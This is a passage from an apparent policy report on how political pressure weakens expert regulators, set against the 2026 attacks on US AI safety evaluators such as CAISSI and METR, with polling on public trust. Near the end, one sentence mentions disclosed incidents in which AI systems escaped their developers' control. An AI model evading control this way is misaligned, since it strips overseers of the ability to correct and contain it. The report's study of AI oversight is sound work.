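Trump's place in the grid is based on his first term. A government can make a bureaucracy more fragile by removing its legal protections, and a leader who could once only obstruct it might then be able to capture or dismantle it.

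Hungary shows how a populist government can capture regulators. Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to rewrite the constitution. The new government let ministries dismiss civil servants without giving a reason, until the Constitutional Court struck down the rule, and the party filled a new media regulator with its own nominees for nine-year terms. The data protection commissioner, András Jóri, was partway through a six-year term when the government replaced his office with a new authority in January 2012. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in April 2014 that this broke EU law, but by then Jóri's successor had been in the job for more than two years. Hungary had a data protection regulator throughout, but control of it had changed. Bauer, in *Populist governments as a threat from within the state*, calls populists "system deformers" for this reason.

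### Competence, neutrality and the right to decide

People who attack an expert body may claim that it gets things wrong, that it secretly serves a party or donor, or that it should not be making the decision. Turkey's president attacked his central bankers' competence when he insisted that high interest rates cause inflation. Kennedy attacked ACIP's neutrality when he cited its members' conflicts of interest.

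A regulator can answer doubts about its competence with a good record, and doubts about its neutrality with disclosure and balanced appointments. If critics accept that the experts are skilled and honest but deny their right to decide, the regulator can answer them only with a mandate from voters or the legislature.

The Trump administration's formal case against independent agencies is mostly about who has the right to decide. In his order on these agencies, printed in the Federal Register (2025), Trump complains that they have great power without enough accountability to the president and, through him, to the American people. A later order, the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, calls the power to remove policy staff "essential to protecting democratic self-government by an elected President".

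In public, officials have more often attacked civil servants' neutrality. The Government Accountability Project's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit against the policy, quotes a White House fact sheet on dismantling "the deep state" and the budget director, Russell Vought, who said in 2024 that he wanted bureaucrats to be "traumatically affected". The complaint naturally quotes the most damaging remarks, but civil servants could reasonably conclude that officials were questioning their loyalty as well as their place in the constitution.

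### Four legal changes that reach many agencies at once

**White House review.** Since 1993, ordinary departments have had to send significant draft rules to a White House office for review. In February 2025, Trump's Executive Order 14215 extended this requirement to independent agencies for the first time, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026). Where the law allows, the order also lets the budget office stop an agency from spending money on particular activities. It binds every federal employee to the president's and attorney general's reading of the law. It exempts the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions but not its supervision of banks.

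The order remains in force and covers safety regulators. McGuire, who tracks its effects for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must now submit its guidance as well as its rules. The White House can therefore delay a safety rule without replacing any of the engineers who wrote it.

The government can normally fire career civil servants only for a stated cause, and they can appeal. On June 3, 2026, Trump moved about 8,000 of them into Schedule Policy/Career, a category whose members he can remove at will. In *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, Bednar (2026) counts more than 4,800 affected positions in 54 agencies. Most are for senior managers, but some are for epidemiologists and physicians at the CDC. The Commerce Department, which runs the federal AI testing centre, is among the five departments with the most affected positions.

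The administration had first estimated 50,000 transfers. Bednar suspects that it started with fewer to win in court and will add more later. The new category still bans retaliation against whistleblowers, but the employing agency will enforce the ban instead of an outside body, according to the government's personnel office (OPM, 2026). An employee who reports a suppressed safety test would have to ask their own agency for protection.

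Several lawsuits against the policy are pending. The challengers argue that Congress meant the exemption for political appointees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career*, the litigation is complicated because the president makes the transfers himself, and the government maintains that the usual procedural law for agencies does not bind him.

The administration has also claimed that the Constitution lets it fire employees who still have job protections. Federal judge Jesse Furman rejected that claim in October (Wagner 2026, *Judge*). Another judge has since let a fired immigration judge's case proceed (Wagner 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). In September, a court blocked an essay question that asked job applicants how they would advance one of Trump's executive orders, according to AFGE, the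 union that sued.

So far, job cuts have probably mattered more than the new category. The American Institute of Physics cites an estimate that federal science agencies lost nearly 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026.

**Judicial deference.** Under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law for 40 years. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in June 2024 with *Loper Bright*. Judges must now use their "independent judgment", as *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright* explains. The ruling concerns what a law means, so it leaves courts more room to defer to agencies on technical facts, such as whether a chemical is toxic.

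Agencies seem to win less often as a result. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* found that appeals courts upheld 71 percent of 1,558 agency interpretations between 2003 and 2013. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era* puts the rate since the ruling at 57 percent. The comparison is rough because the studies cover different courts, and agencies may now bring or defend different cases. *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (Lucero, 2026) reports a Justice Department lawyer's claim that appeals courts still mostly side with agencies, which fits a 57 percent win rate.

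Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) replies that the fall shows judges correcting agencies that had exceeded their powers. *Loper Bright* can also restrain a hostile administration, because courts no longer defer to officials who reinterpret a safety law to weaken it.

**Removal of agency heads.** In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the law that let presidents fire members of the Federal Trade Commission only for cause. It overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected such commissions. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officials "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people" only if the president can remove them (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*).

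The ruling formally concerns one commission, and the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can probably now remove members of dozens of agencies at will. The Court did not decide how the ruling affects lower-ranking officers, and the dissenters warned that its reasoning might extend to the civil service.

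Congress could still bar a commission from acting without a minimum number of members or a supermajority vote. On a commission balanced by party, a supermajority rule would give the minority a veto. It would also slow the commission and might paralyse it, a serious drawback for an AI regulator that has to respond to a dangerous model within days.

Three of the four changes give more power to the president, while the fourth, *Loper Bright*, moves power to the courts. The first three are therefore a shared cause of failure in the sense of the common-shock model. Even an AI commission with its own statute, budget and expert staff would still depend on the president's restraint.

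### The field that studied online disinformation

The closest precedent for AI evaluation is a small field that grew up after Russia's interference in the 2016 US election. Its members studied disinformation (falsehoods spread to deceive) and misinformation, which includes honest mistakes. Like AI evaluators, they relied on philanthropists for money and on technology companies for access, and they advised the government but had no legal powers.

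In 2020 four organisations formed the Election Integrity Partnership, after consulting the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. They were the Stanford Internet Observatory, the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, the analytics company Graphika and a research lab at the Atlantic Council, a think tank. Staff and students looked for false claims about voting and reported some to social media platforms. They flagged 4,832 links. The platforms acted on about 35 percent, usually by adding a label, including 13 percent that they removed. A follow-up, the Virality Project, monitored claims about COVID-19 vaccines in 2021.

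| Date | What ended or shrank | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|
| May to August 2022 | Disinformation Governance Board, Department of Homeland Security | The department paused it after three weeks of criticism, then closed it |
| After November 2022 | Election Integrity Partnership | The partners chose not to work on the 2024 election |
| June 2024 | Stanford Internet Observatory's election research | Expiring grants, legal costs and staff departures |
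| December 2024 | Global Engagement Center, State Department | Congress let its authority expire |
| February 2025 | FBI Foreign Influence Task Force; CISA's disinformation work | The new administration's decision |
| April 2025 | The Global Engagement Center's successor; research grants | The new administration's decision |
| August 2025 | Most of the intelligence agencies' Foreign Malign Influence Center | The new administration's decision |

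The campaign against disinformation research began in the courts. In May 2022, Missouri and Louisiana sued the Biden administration, alleging that it had pressed platforms to censor lawful speech. After Elon Musk bought Twitter that autumn, he gave journalists internal messages showing the company's contacts with officials and researchers. In January 2023, House Republicans set up a subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government, led by Jim Jordan. It demanded years of records from universities and subpoenaed Stanford. In May 2023, two plaintiffs in the Missouri case sued Stanford and individual researchers.

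On July 4, 2023, a federal judge in Louisiana barred many officials from urging platforms to remove lawful posts, or from working with the Stanford observatory and its projects for that purpose. The State Department cancelled a regular meeting with Facebook the next day. An appeals court soon dropped the ban on working with researchers, and in June 2024 the Supreme Court threw out the rest of the order, 6–3, in *Murthy v. Missouri*. The majority held that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue because they had not shown that their posts were likely to be removed because of government pressure rather than the platforms' own policies, and it did not decide whether officials had broken the law.

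The decision came 13 days after news broke that Stanford was winding down the observatory's election work. The observatory's founding director, Alex Stamos, had left in November, and Stanford did not renew the contract of its research manager, Renée DiResta. The inquiries and lawsuits had cost the university millions of dollars. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory, whose work on child safety continued, and said that the founding grants were running out. Both the legal pressure and the loss of grants may have contributed, since few donors want to fund a project that attracts subpoenas.

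The Global Engagement Center was a government office whose job was to counter foreign propaganda. It had about 120 staff and a budget of $61 million. Republicans objected that it had funded groups that rated American news outlets, and in December 2024 Congress declined to renew it. The State Department moved some of the staff to a smaller office, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed four months later.

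The cuts at CISA went well beyond disinformation. In February 2025 the agency put staff who had worked on the subject on leave, and in March it stopped funding a centre that warned local election offices about cyberattacks. By mid-year about a third of its roughly 3,300 employees had left. In April the National Science Foundation, a major funder of university research, said it would no longer support work against misinformation if the work could be used to restrict free speech. It cancelled hundreds of grants in several fields, including misinformation research. A judge later ordered the government to restore many of the grants held by University of California researchers.

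### How much fell, and through which links

Every federal unit in the table closed or lost its old role. Outside the government, the damage was much more uneven. Of the four organisations in the Election Integrity Partnership, only Stanford's observatory gave up election research. The University of Washington's centre studied rumours during the 2024 campaign. In 2025, the EU made its voluntary code on disinformation part of its main law on online platforms. The worked example's 80 percent chance of collapse in a backlash therefore looks about right, or even low, for measures with the same political patron, but far too high for the rest.

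The timing also suggests that the change of patron mattered more than public opinion. The field shrank piece by piece from 2022 to 2024, while Democrats held the White House, and then most of the remaining federal work disappeared within about seven months of Trump's second inauguration. Public opinion can't have changed that fast. But the earlier campaign had given the new administration a list of targets and a label for them, the "censorship-industrial complex".

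Shared funding and data sources linked organisations that had different patrons. Stanford and the University of Washington had shared a federal research grant of about $3 million, and the grant cancellations of 2025 reached researchers who had never reported a post to a platform. Twitter ended free data access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking popular posts, in August 2024. Those decisions were partly commercial, but they hurt researchers in every country, including researchers nobody had criticised. An AI evaluator that relies on a developer's goodwill for access to models could lose that access in the same way.

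### Whether the field had overreached

Critics had a serious argument about who had the right to judge lawful posts. No legislature had asked university researchers to tell companies which of these posts might break their rules, and the researchers' contacts with CISA made the arrangement look official. CISA's definitions included "malinformation", meaning true information used to mislead or harm. The Virality Project also told platforms that true stories of vaccine side effects could increase hesitancy. Stanford replied that the project was describing what people were posting, not asking for removals, and that platforms made every decision.

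The platforms' mistakes made that reply less persuasive. Twitter blocked a newspaper story about Hunter Biden's laptop in October 2020, and Facebook removed claims that COVID-19 was man-made for several months in 2021. The Stanford researchers didn't make either decision, but few members of the public would have distinguished them from the platforms.

Critics questioned the neutrality of enforcement, which fell mostly on the right. Mosleh and colleagues studied this imbalance in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (2024). Twitter accounts that had used a pro-Trump hashtag before the 2020 election were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended as those that had used a pro-Biden one. The pro-Trump accounts had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites. So a neutral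 rule could have produced the imbalance, although this doesn't show that researchers or platforms were fair in any particular case.

Some academics also doubted the field's competence. Budak and colleagues argued in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) that most people see little false content and that exposure is concentrated among a fringe motivated to seek it out. If so, public warnings about the threat were often exaggerated.

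Some of the accusations were false. Critics publicised a claim that the partnership had classed 22 million tweets as misinformation for Twitter to act on. That figure was the researchers' count, made after the election, of tweets about the rumours they had studied. They had sent the platforms fewer than 5,000 links. One of these critics, the Foundation for Freedom Online, now compares AI evaluators with disinformation researchers.

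Congress could have met the better objections by forbidding officials to ask for the removal of lawful speech, or by requiring researchers to publish every report they sent to a platform. Its one clear decision, to let the Global Engagement Center expire, was a legitimate democratic choice. But nobody had argued against warning county election offices about hackers. The loss of those warnings was a collapse rather than a democratic choice, because they ended only through the issuing agency's association with a different programme.

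### Agencies and fields that survived

Disinformation research is a well-known precedent because the attacks on it succeeded. Bauer and Becker also chose their four countries to illustrate strategies, so their work can't show how often populists succeed. Carola Binder's review of central banks included the many that faced no pressure, but there is no comparable count for regulators. Most of the 54 agencies on Bednar's list have attracted little attention, and some may be working much as before.

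Climate science would instead have suggested that expert bodies can survive such attacks. In 2009, hackers released emails from the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit, and critics accused its scientists of manipulating data. Several inquiries found no fraud, though some criticised the scientists' lack of openness. The unit survived, as did the UN's climate panel, which had relied on its work.

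Counting the organisations that survive can understate the damage, because an organisation may survive by giving up the work that made it a target. Three of the Election Integrity Partnership's four members kept studying elections, but their joint system for reporting false claims to platforms did not outlast the partnership.

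## Survey evidence on whom the public trusts to govern AI

Politicians who attack expert bodies often claim to speak for a public that has lost faith in those bodies. Polls can test that claim and give some idea of whether distrust of scientists in general extends to the people who would govern AI.

### Whether trust in scientists has fallen

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, regularly asks how much confidence people have in scientists "to act in the best interests of the public". *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that in an October 2025 survey of 5,111 adults, 77 percent had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence, down from 87 percent in April 2020. Nearly all of the fall was among Republicans, whose figure dropped from 85 to 63 percent by December 2021 and was 65 percent in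 the latest survey. Among Democrats the figure went from 91 to 90 percent, although the share with a great deal of confidence fell from 55 percent in late 2020 to 44 percent.

Trust in scientists therefore fell once, during the pandemic and mostly in one party, and has roughly held since. The General Social Survey, a much older series, also shows little long-run decline. *The surprising truth about trust in science* reports that the share of Americans with at least some confidence in the scientific community has stayed above 80 percent for 50 years. But the share with a great deal of confidence fell sharply in 2022, as part of a wider loss of trust in civic institutions. Pew still finds more confidence in scientists than in journalists, business leaders or elected officials.

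Americans are less sure that scientists should have a say in policy. In a 2024 Pew survey reported in Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024), 51 percent wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates about scientific issues, while 48 percent wanted them to establish the facts and stay out. Only 35 percent of Republicans favoured an active role, against 67 percent of Democrats. Since 66 percent of Republicans had confidence in scientists at the time, at least three in ten Republicans must have trusted scientists but not wanted them in policy debates. An AI evaluator that publishes test results might keep these people's trust but lose it if it called for a pause in development.

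The survey of almost 72,000 people that Sobkowicz cites found a similar pattern. Cologna, Mede and colleagues ran it between November 2022 and August 2023 and reported the results in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025). Respondents answered twelve questions about scientists' competence, integrity, goodwill and openness, on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The average was 3.62, and no country had low trust overall. Competence scored highest, at 4.02, and openness lowest, at 3.33. While 78 percent of people thought scientists were qualified to do high-impact research, 57 percent thought most scientists were honest and only 42 percent thought they paid attention to other people's views. People will therefore be more receptive to a politician who calls experts arrogant or biased than to one who calls them incompetent.

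The study surveyed people only once, so it can't show whether trust has fallen. But it suggests the American split is not inevitable. In most of the countries, Cologna and colleagues found no credible evidence that trust in scientists depended on political orientation, and in some Eastern European, Southeast Asian and African countries, right-leaning people trusted scientists more. They suggest that political leaders' attitudes may explain such differences better than voters' ideology. If so, AI evaluators could lose the trust of one party's voters fairly quickly once its leaders turned against them.

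### Concern about AI

Reports of AI polls often merge concern about the technology, support for rules, and trust in the people who would apply them. A person can hold one of these attitudes without the others, such as someone who fears AI but thinks the people testing it are frauds. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, measured perceived risk separately from trust in government and AI companies, and treated both as possible influences on support for restrictions.

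Four American polls took place within three weeks of one another in September and October 2026, around the time of the attacks on AI safety advocates.

- Rasmussen Reports, whose results tend to favour Republicans, surveyed 1,074 likely voters on September 16, 17 and 20 for *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*.
- YouGov, a commercial pollster without a party alignment, polled for *The Economist* on September 18–21. Its respondents included 1,401 registered voters, according to The Economist/YouGov (2026), and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) gives the results by party.
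- AP-NORC, a nonpartisan partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28. The results are in Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.
- Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, ran its survey on October 1–5 and reported the findings on regulation in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

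| View | Poll | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov | – | 53% | 29% |
| AI is developing too quickly | Labow, AP-NORC | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| More anxious than hopeful about AI | Navigator Research | 40% | 46% | 34% |
| Government needs to regulate AI | Rasmussen Reports | 64% | – | – |
| Want more regulation of AI | Navigator Research | 66% | 74% | 61% |

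Democrats and Republicans differ by 24 points on whether the risks of AI are very serious, but by only 13 on whether to regulate it more. Evidently many Republicans who don't consider the risks very serious still want more regulation.

In July, before the attacks, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84 percent of Republicans and 85 percent of Democrats thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society. Those figures group the mildly uneasy with the terrified, so the parties could already have differed greatly in how strongly they felt. The 24-point gap therefore did not necessarily open in two months.

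A question that YouGov has repeated is a better guide. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45 to 44 percent. The gap began to open before the attacks. In May, The Washington Times (2026) reported on a poll in which Democrats' and Republicans' views of AI companies had moved apart since 2024.

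A few years earlier, Republicans were the more worried party. In Pew's surveys of 2021 and 2023, when a Democrat was president, they were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI (Tech Brew, 2025). Some of the concern may be distrust of whoever is in charge, as seems to happen with science. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Democrats who think the country is losing ground in science rose by 28 points, while the share of Republicans who think so fell by 12 points.

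Republicans did become more favourable towards AI itself around the time of the attacks. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 54 percent had a favourable view in early October, up from 47 percent in September but roughly the same as in December 2025. Trump's AI summit in September, where he argued that the companies should regulate themselves, may not have caused the change, since most Americans had heard little or nothing about it.

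### Support for rules

Support for regulation did not fall after the attacks. It was six points higher in Navigator Research's October poll than in December 2025, and Rasmussen Reports found a three-point rise between March and September. The two pollsters lean in opposite political directions and asked different questions, yet each found that about two-thirds of people wanted regulation. AP-NORC found that about eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, thought keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government.

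Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested which kinds of AI rules people prefer. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals and asked them to choose one from each pair. They varied the features of the proposals at random so that they could measure how much each feature mattered. Putting safety ahead of innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points. People also preferred government to company control, and international to national rules, but by only about three points each. Left–right ideology made no clear difference to these preferences.

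People with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else did. They are also more likely than most people to know a legislator or run a company, so policy may follow their preferences more closely than the average person's. None of the proposals was attributed to a politician, a party or an expert body, so the results show what people want before a political fight begins. A proposal could lose some supporters once the party they oppose sponsored it.

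### Trust in those who would apply the rules

Navigator asked people to pick the three entities they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry came first, with 48 percent. A new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration got 33 percent, and AI companies and an international organisation got 21 percent each. Seventeen percent trusted none of those listed.

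This result is encouraging for evaluators, but the wording helped. The poll called the experts "independent", which critics of METR and similar organisations deny that those groups are. About half of respondents also left the experts out of their three choices. Probably few had a particular evaluator in mind, because in the same poll 83 percent were unfamiliar with Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and 65 percent with OpenAI's Sam Altman. Evaluators are surely more obscure, so if a politician calls one of them a partisan front, that may be the first thing most voters hear about it.

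Americans are divided over whether to trust their government to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 44 percent trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 47 percent had little or no trust in it. Neither party has a clear lead on the issue. Labow reports that 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. Navigator Research found that 44 percent trusted neither party on AI or weren't sure, compared with 20 percent on immigration.

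Naming politicians is enough to divide people by party even on AI regulation. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said that Kamala Harris, the Democrat whom Trump beat in 2024, would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. That 65-point gap was the smallest on any issue in the survey.

AI experts are also more optimistic about the technology than the public is. In 2024, Pew put many of the same questions to about 5,400 American adults and about 1,000 AI experts. Among the experts, 56 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. But just under 60 percent of each group worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would go too far. Pew drew its experts from AI conferences, and most don't test models for dangerous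 abilities. An opponent could therefore quote optimistic AI experts against the evaluators who do, and the public would have trouble telling whose expertise was relevant.

### Experiments on who endorses a policy

Few researchers seem to have tested this directly by showing people the same AI safety policy with different endorsers, or by attaching a party label to the experts behind it. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* instead showed voters statements about AI by prominent people with the names removed.

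*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports the nearest experiment on AI, with 2,144 participants, in which a chatbot tried to correct people's misconceptions. The chatbot changed fewer minds when the researchers had told participants that it was biased against their party. People might similarly discount an evaluator's findings if the evaluator were labelled as partisan, although they may judge a human expert differently from a chatbot.

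Research on COVID-19 policy comes closer to the missing test. In *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies across countries*, Flores and colleagues (2022) asked nearly 13,000 people in seven countries about policies attributed to different sponsors. Liberals and conservatives each favored a policy more when their own side's politicians proposed it. Policies from nonpartisan experts or from coalitions of both sides won wider support. This suggests that expert backing helps mainly while both sides see the experts as nonpartisan, and a political backlash attacks that reputation.

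Some people respond much less to experts than others do. In *Anti-intellectualism and the Mass Public's Response to the Covid-19 Pandemic*, Merkley and Loewen (2020) surveyed 27,615 Canadians between March and July 2020. They measured anti-intellectualism, which they defined as a generalised distrust of experts, using people's trust in doctors, scientists, economists, professors and others. When health officials began to recommend masks, use rose from 21 to 81 percent among the most trusting people, but only to 46 percent among people more distrustful than 95 percent of the sample. They found no such pattern for left–right ideology.

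An accompanying experiment asked people to choose between news stories about the pandemic. The most trusting were seven points more likely to pick a story if its headline featured an expert. The effect disappeared at a distrust score of about 0.5, and the average Canadian scored 0.36. Featuring an expert made no difference to distrustful people, rather than putting them off. Merkley and Loewen could not assign distrust at random, so some related trait may explain part of these results. They also found no sign that trust fell when officials reversed their advice on masks. That is mildly reassuring for AI evaluators, who will sometimes have to admit that an earlier test was wrong.

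Political rhetoric can make distrust of experts matter more. Merkley (2020), in *Anti-Intellectualism, Populism, and Motivated Resistance to Expert Consensus*, found in a survey of 3,600 Americans that people who distrusted experts were more likely to reject scientific positions on subjects including climate change and nuclear power. Some participants were randomly assigned to read populist rhetoric, which made distrustful people rely more on their distrust when they judged what experts agreed on, even if the rhetoric did not mention experts. A populist campaign about another subject could thus weaken the effect of an AI safety report. This form of trust spillover makes existing distrust more relevant and may not create new distrust.

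### Why broad support need not protect an institution

Federal science funding is a recent example. Kennedy and Kikuchi found that 84 percent of Americans, including 76 percent of Republicans, thought government investment in research worthwhile, but the Trump administration still cut the number of grants and the size of the scientific workforce. Public support was of some use, since members of Congress from both parties tried to reverse some of the cuts, as Scientific American reports. But they acted only after the administration had made or proposed them.

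Part of the reason is that people can want something without voting on it. In October, only 21 percent of Americans put AI among their top five issues for the president and Congress, according to Navigator Research, compared with 61 percent for inflation and the cost of living. So although 66 percent want more regulation, at most about a fifth of Americans both want it and rank AI that high. But the share who rank AI in their top five has risen from 7 percent in December 2025, and if it keeps rising, closing a safety body will become riskier for a politician.

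Support for regulation is also too general to protect any one organisation. A president could end a testing programme, announce new rules against AI scams and truthfully claim to be regulating AI. Voters who wanted "more regulation" might be satisfied, especially if they had never heard of the programme. Republicans who like the president and also want safeguards could easily reconcile the two by accepting that the old testers were biased and the new rules are better.

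Public support should therefore protect a measure more when legislators must vote publicly to repeal it than when an official can end it without a vote. Legislators who repealed a popular AI safety law would give their opponents a recorded vote to campaign on, whereas an official might cancel a voluntary testing agreement without any news coverage.

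## Direct observation: the attacks on US AI safety evaluators in 2026

In 2026 the US government's AI testing centre lost two directors, stopped publishing its reports and took a new name. None of these changes required a vote by legislators. In September a much louder campaign began against METR and the effective altruism movement. Most of the centre's troubles came before that campaign, which is a reason not to treat the two as one backlash.

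### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Congress passed no law to create it. Its access to models depended on developers, who had voluntarily agreed to share details with it and follow the administration's testing guidelines.

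After Donald Trump returned to office, the institute's first director left, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, describes this as a shift in emphasis from safety to standards and innovation. The centre continued to test models and in September 2025 published a critical evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

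In April 2026 the administration hired a new director for the centre and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

The centre took its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), this autumn. Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The work did not obviously change with the name. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page that the agency updated on September 30, still lists testing and evaluation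 among its tasks. But the centre depends heavily on its reputation, and it has had three names in three years, no permanent director since July and no recent public reports.

The federal centre is also very small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, roughly seven times the centre's annual budget. Even OpenAI, whose models the centre exists to test, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

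In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two former officials who wanted anonymity to protect current staff. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings on cybersecurity or bioweapons to please the industry. Others think that closeness to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, since the centre might get a bigger budget but lose the freedom to publish unfavourable findings.

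The centre never had the Federal Reserve's kind of independence. It is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss, so the White House could always have given it orders through the department. The informal line mainly makes such orders harder for Congress or a court to trace. A permanent director, a larger budget or a return to publishing would support the optimistic reading, but none of these had happened by the time of the story. The pessimistic reading is hard to test because outsiders can't tell whether officials have altered findings that the centre doesn't publish.

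The halt in publication is at least a partial collapse. The centre may still be testing models and briefing officials, but other people can no longer use its results. Meanwhile, new evidence was making AI look less safe, as developers disclosed incidents in which AI systems had escaped their control.

### Coxon, Amodei and the administration

On September 8, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on Twitter. He believed the company was "gambling with our lives" (Alexander 2026, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*). His thread had 173 million views by September 25 (Johnston 2026, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at 10 percent.

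Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compared this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, and said Anthropic would grant this access whatever its rivals did. He named one possible evaluator, METR.

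Opponents of regulation had a strong reason to look into METR, because Amodei was now proposing that companies give an organization like it a permanent place inside them. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and became independent in late 2023. It once described its tests for companies as informal pilots, in a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. By the time of its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), it had access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It had also investigated an incident that summer between an OpenAI system and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

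The administration's public statements were mostly about the effective altruism movement and its ideas. In mid-September a Pentagon account said the country wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House reposted it. Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". Forlini also quotes the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, calling effective altruism's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". Curi reports that some White House officials also privately thought existing evaluators were too close to the leading AI companies. One official said that if the companies found the situation so dire, they were free to slow down their own models.

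Yet on September 29 leading developers signed a White House accord in which they pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The administration thus endorsed outside testing within about two weeks of denouncing the movement associated with it. The vaccine studies suggested that politicians might attack the testers while still supporting tests, and this looks like an example. But the accord is voluntary, and the administration has not said how it will check that companies comply.

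### Ten thousand tweets

Tyler Johnston's article in the newsletter Model Republic is the most detailed study of the campaign. Johnston is not neutral, because he runs the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for closer oversight of AI companies.

Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting criticism of AI safety advocates. Johnston then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. Versions of these arguments had long circulated, but each spiked immediately after Coxon resigned. Johnston thinks Amodei's essay explains why METR became a target.

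Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups that the industry funds. Johnston names Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, two advocacy groups with industry backing, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Other frequent posters had no known industry ties, and a few were on the left and dismissed safety fears as hype. Johnston concludes that the critics were running the kind of well-funded influence campaign they accused the safety groups of running.

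The method can't support a claim that strong. Johnston picked the accounts because they were pushing the criticism, so the sample can't show what share of all the criticism came from people with industry ties. We would also expect a sudden spike if thousands of people had independently read the same viral thread. Johnston accepted that many well-funded groups were trying to spread warnings about AI, but did not map that side in the same way. The analysis does show that people with money or power at stake took a prominent part. Together with the official statements, that is enough to call the episode a political backlash, but it doesn't prove that anyone coordinated it.

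### Donors, colleagues and spouses

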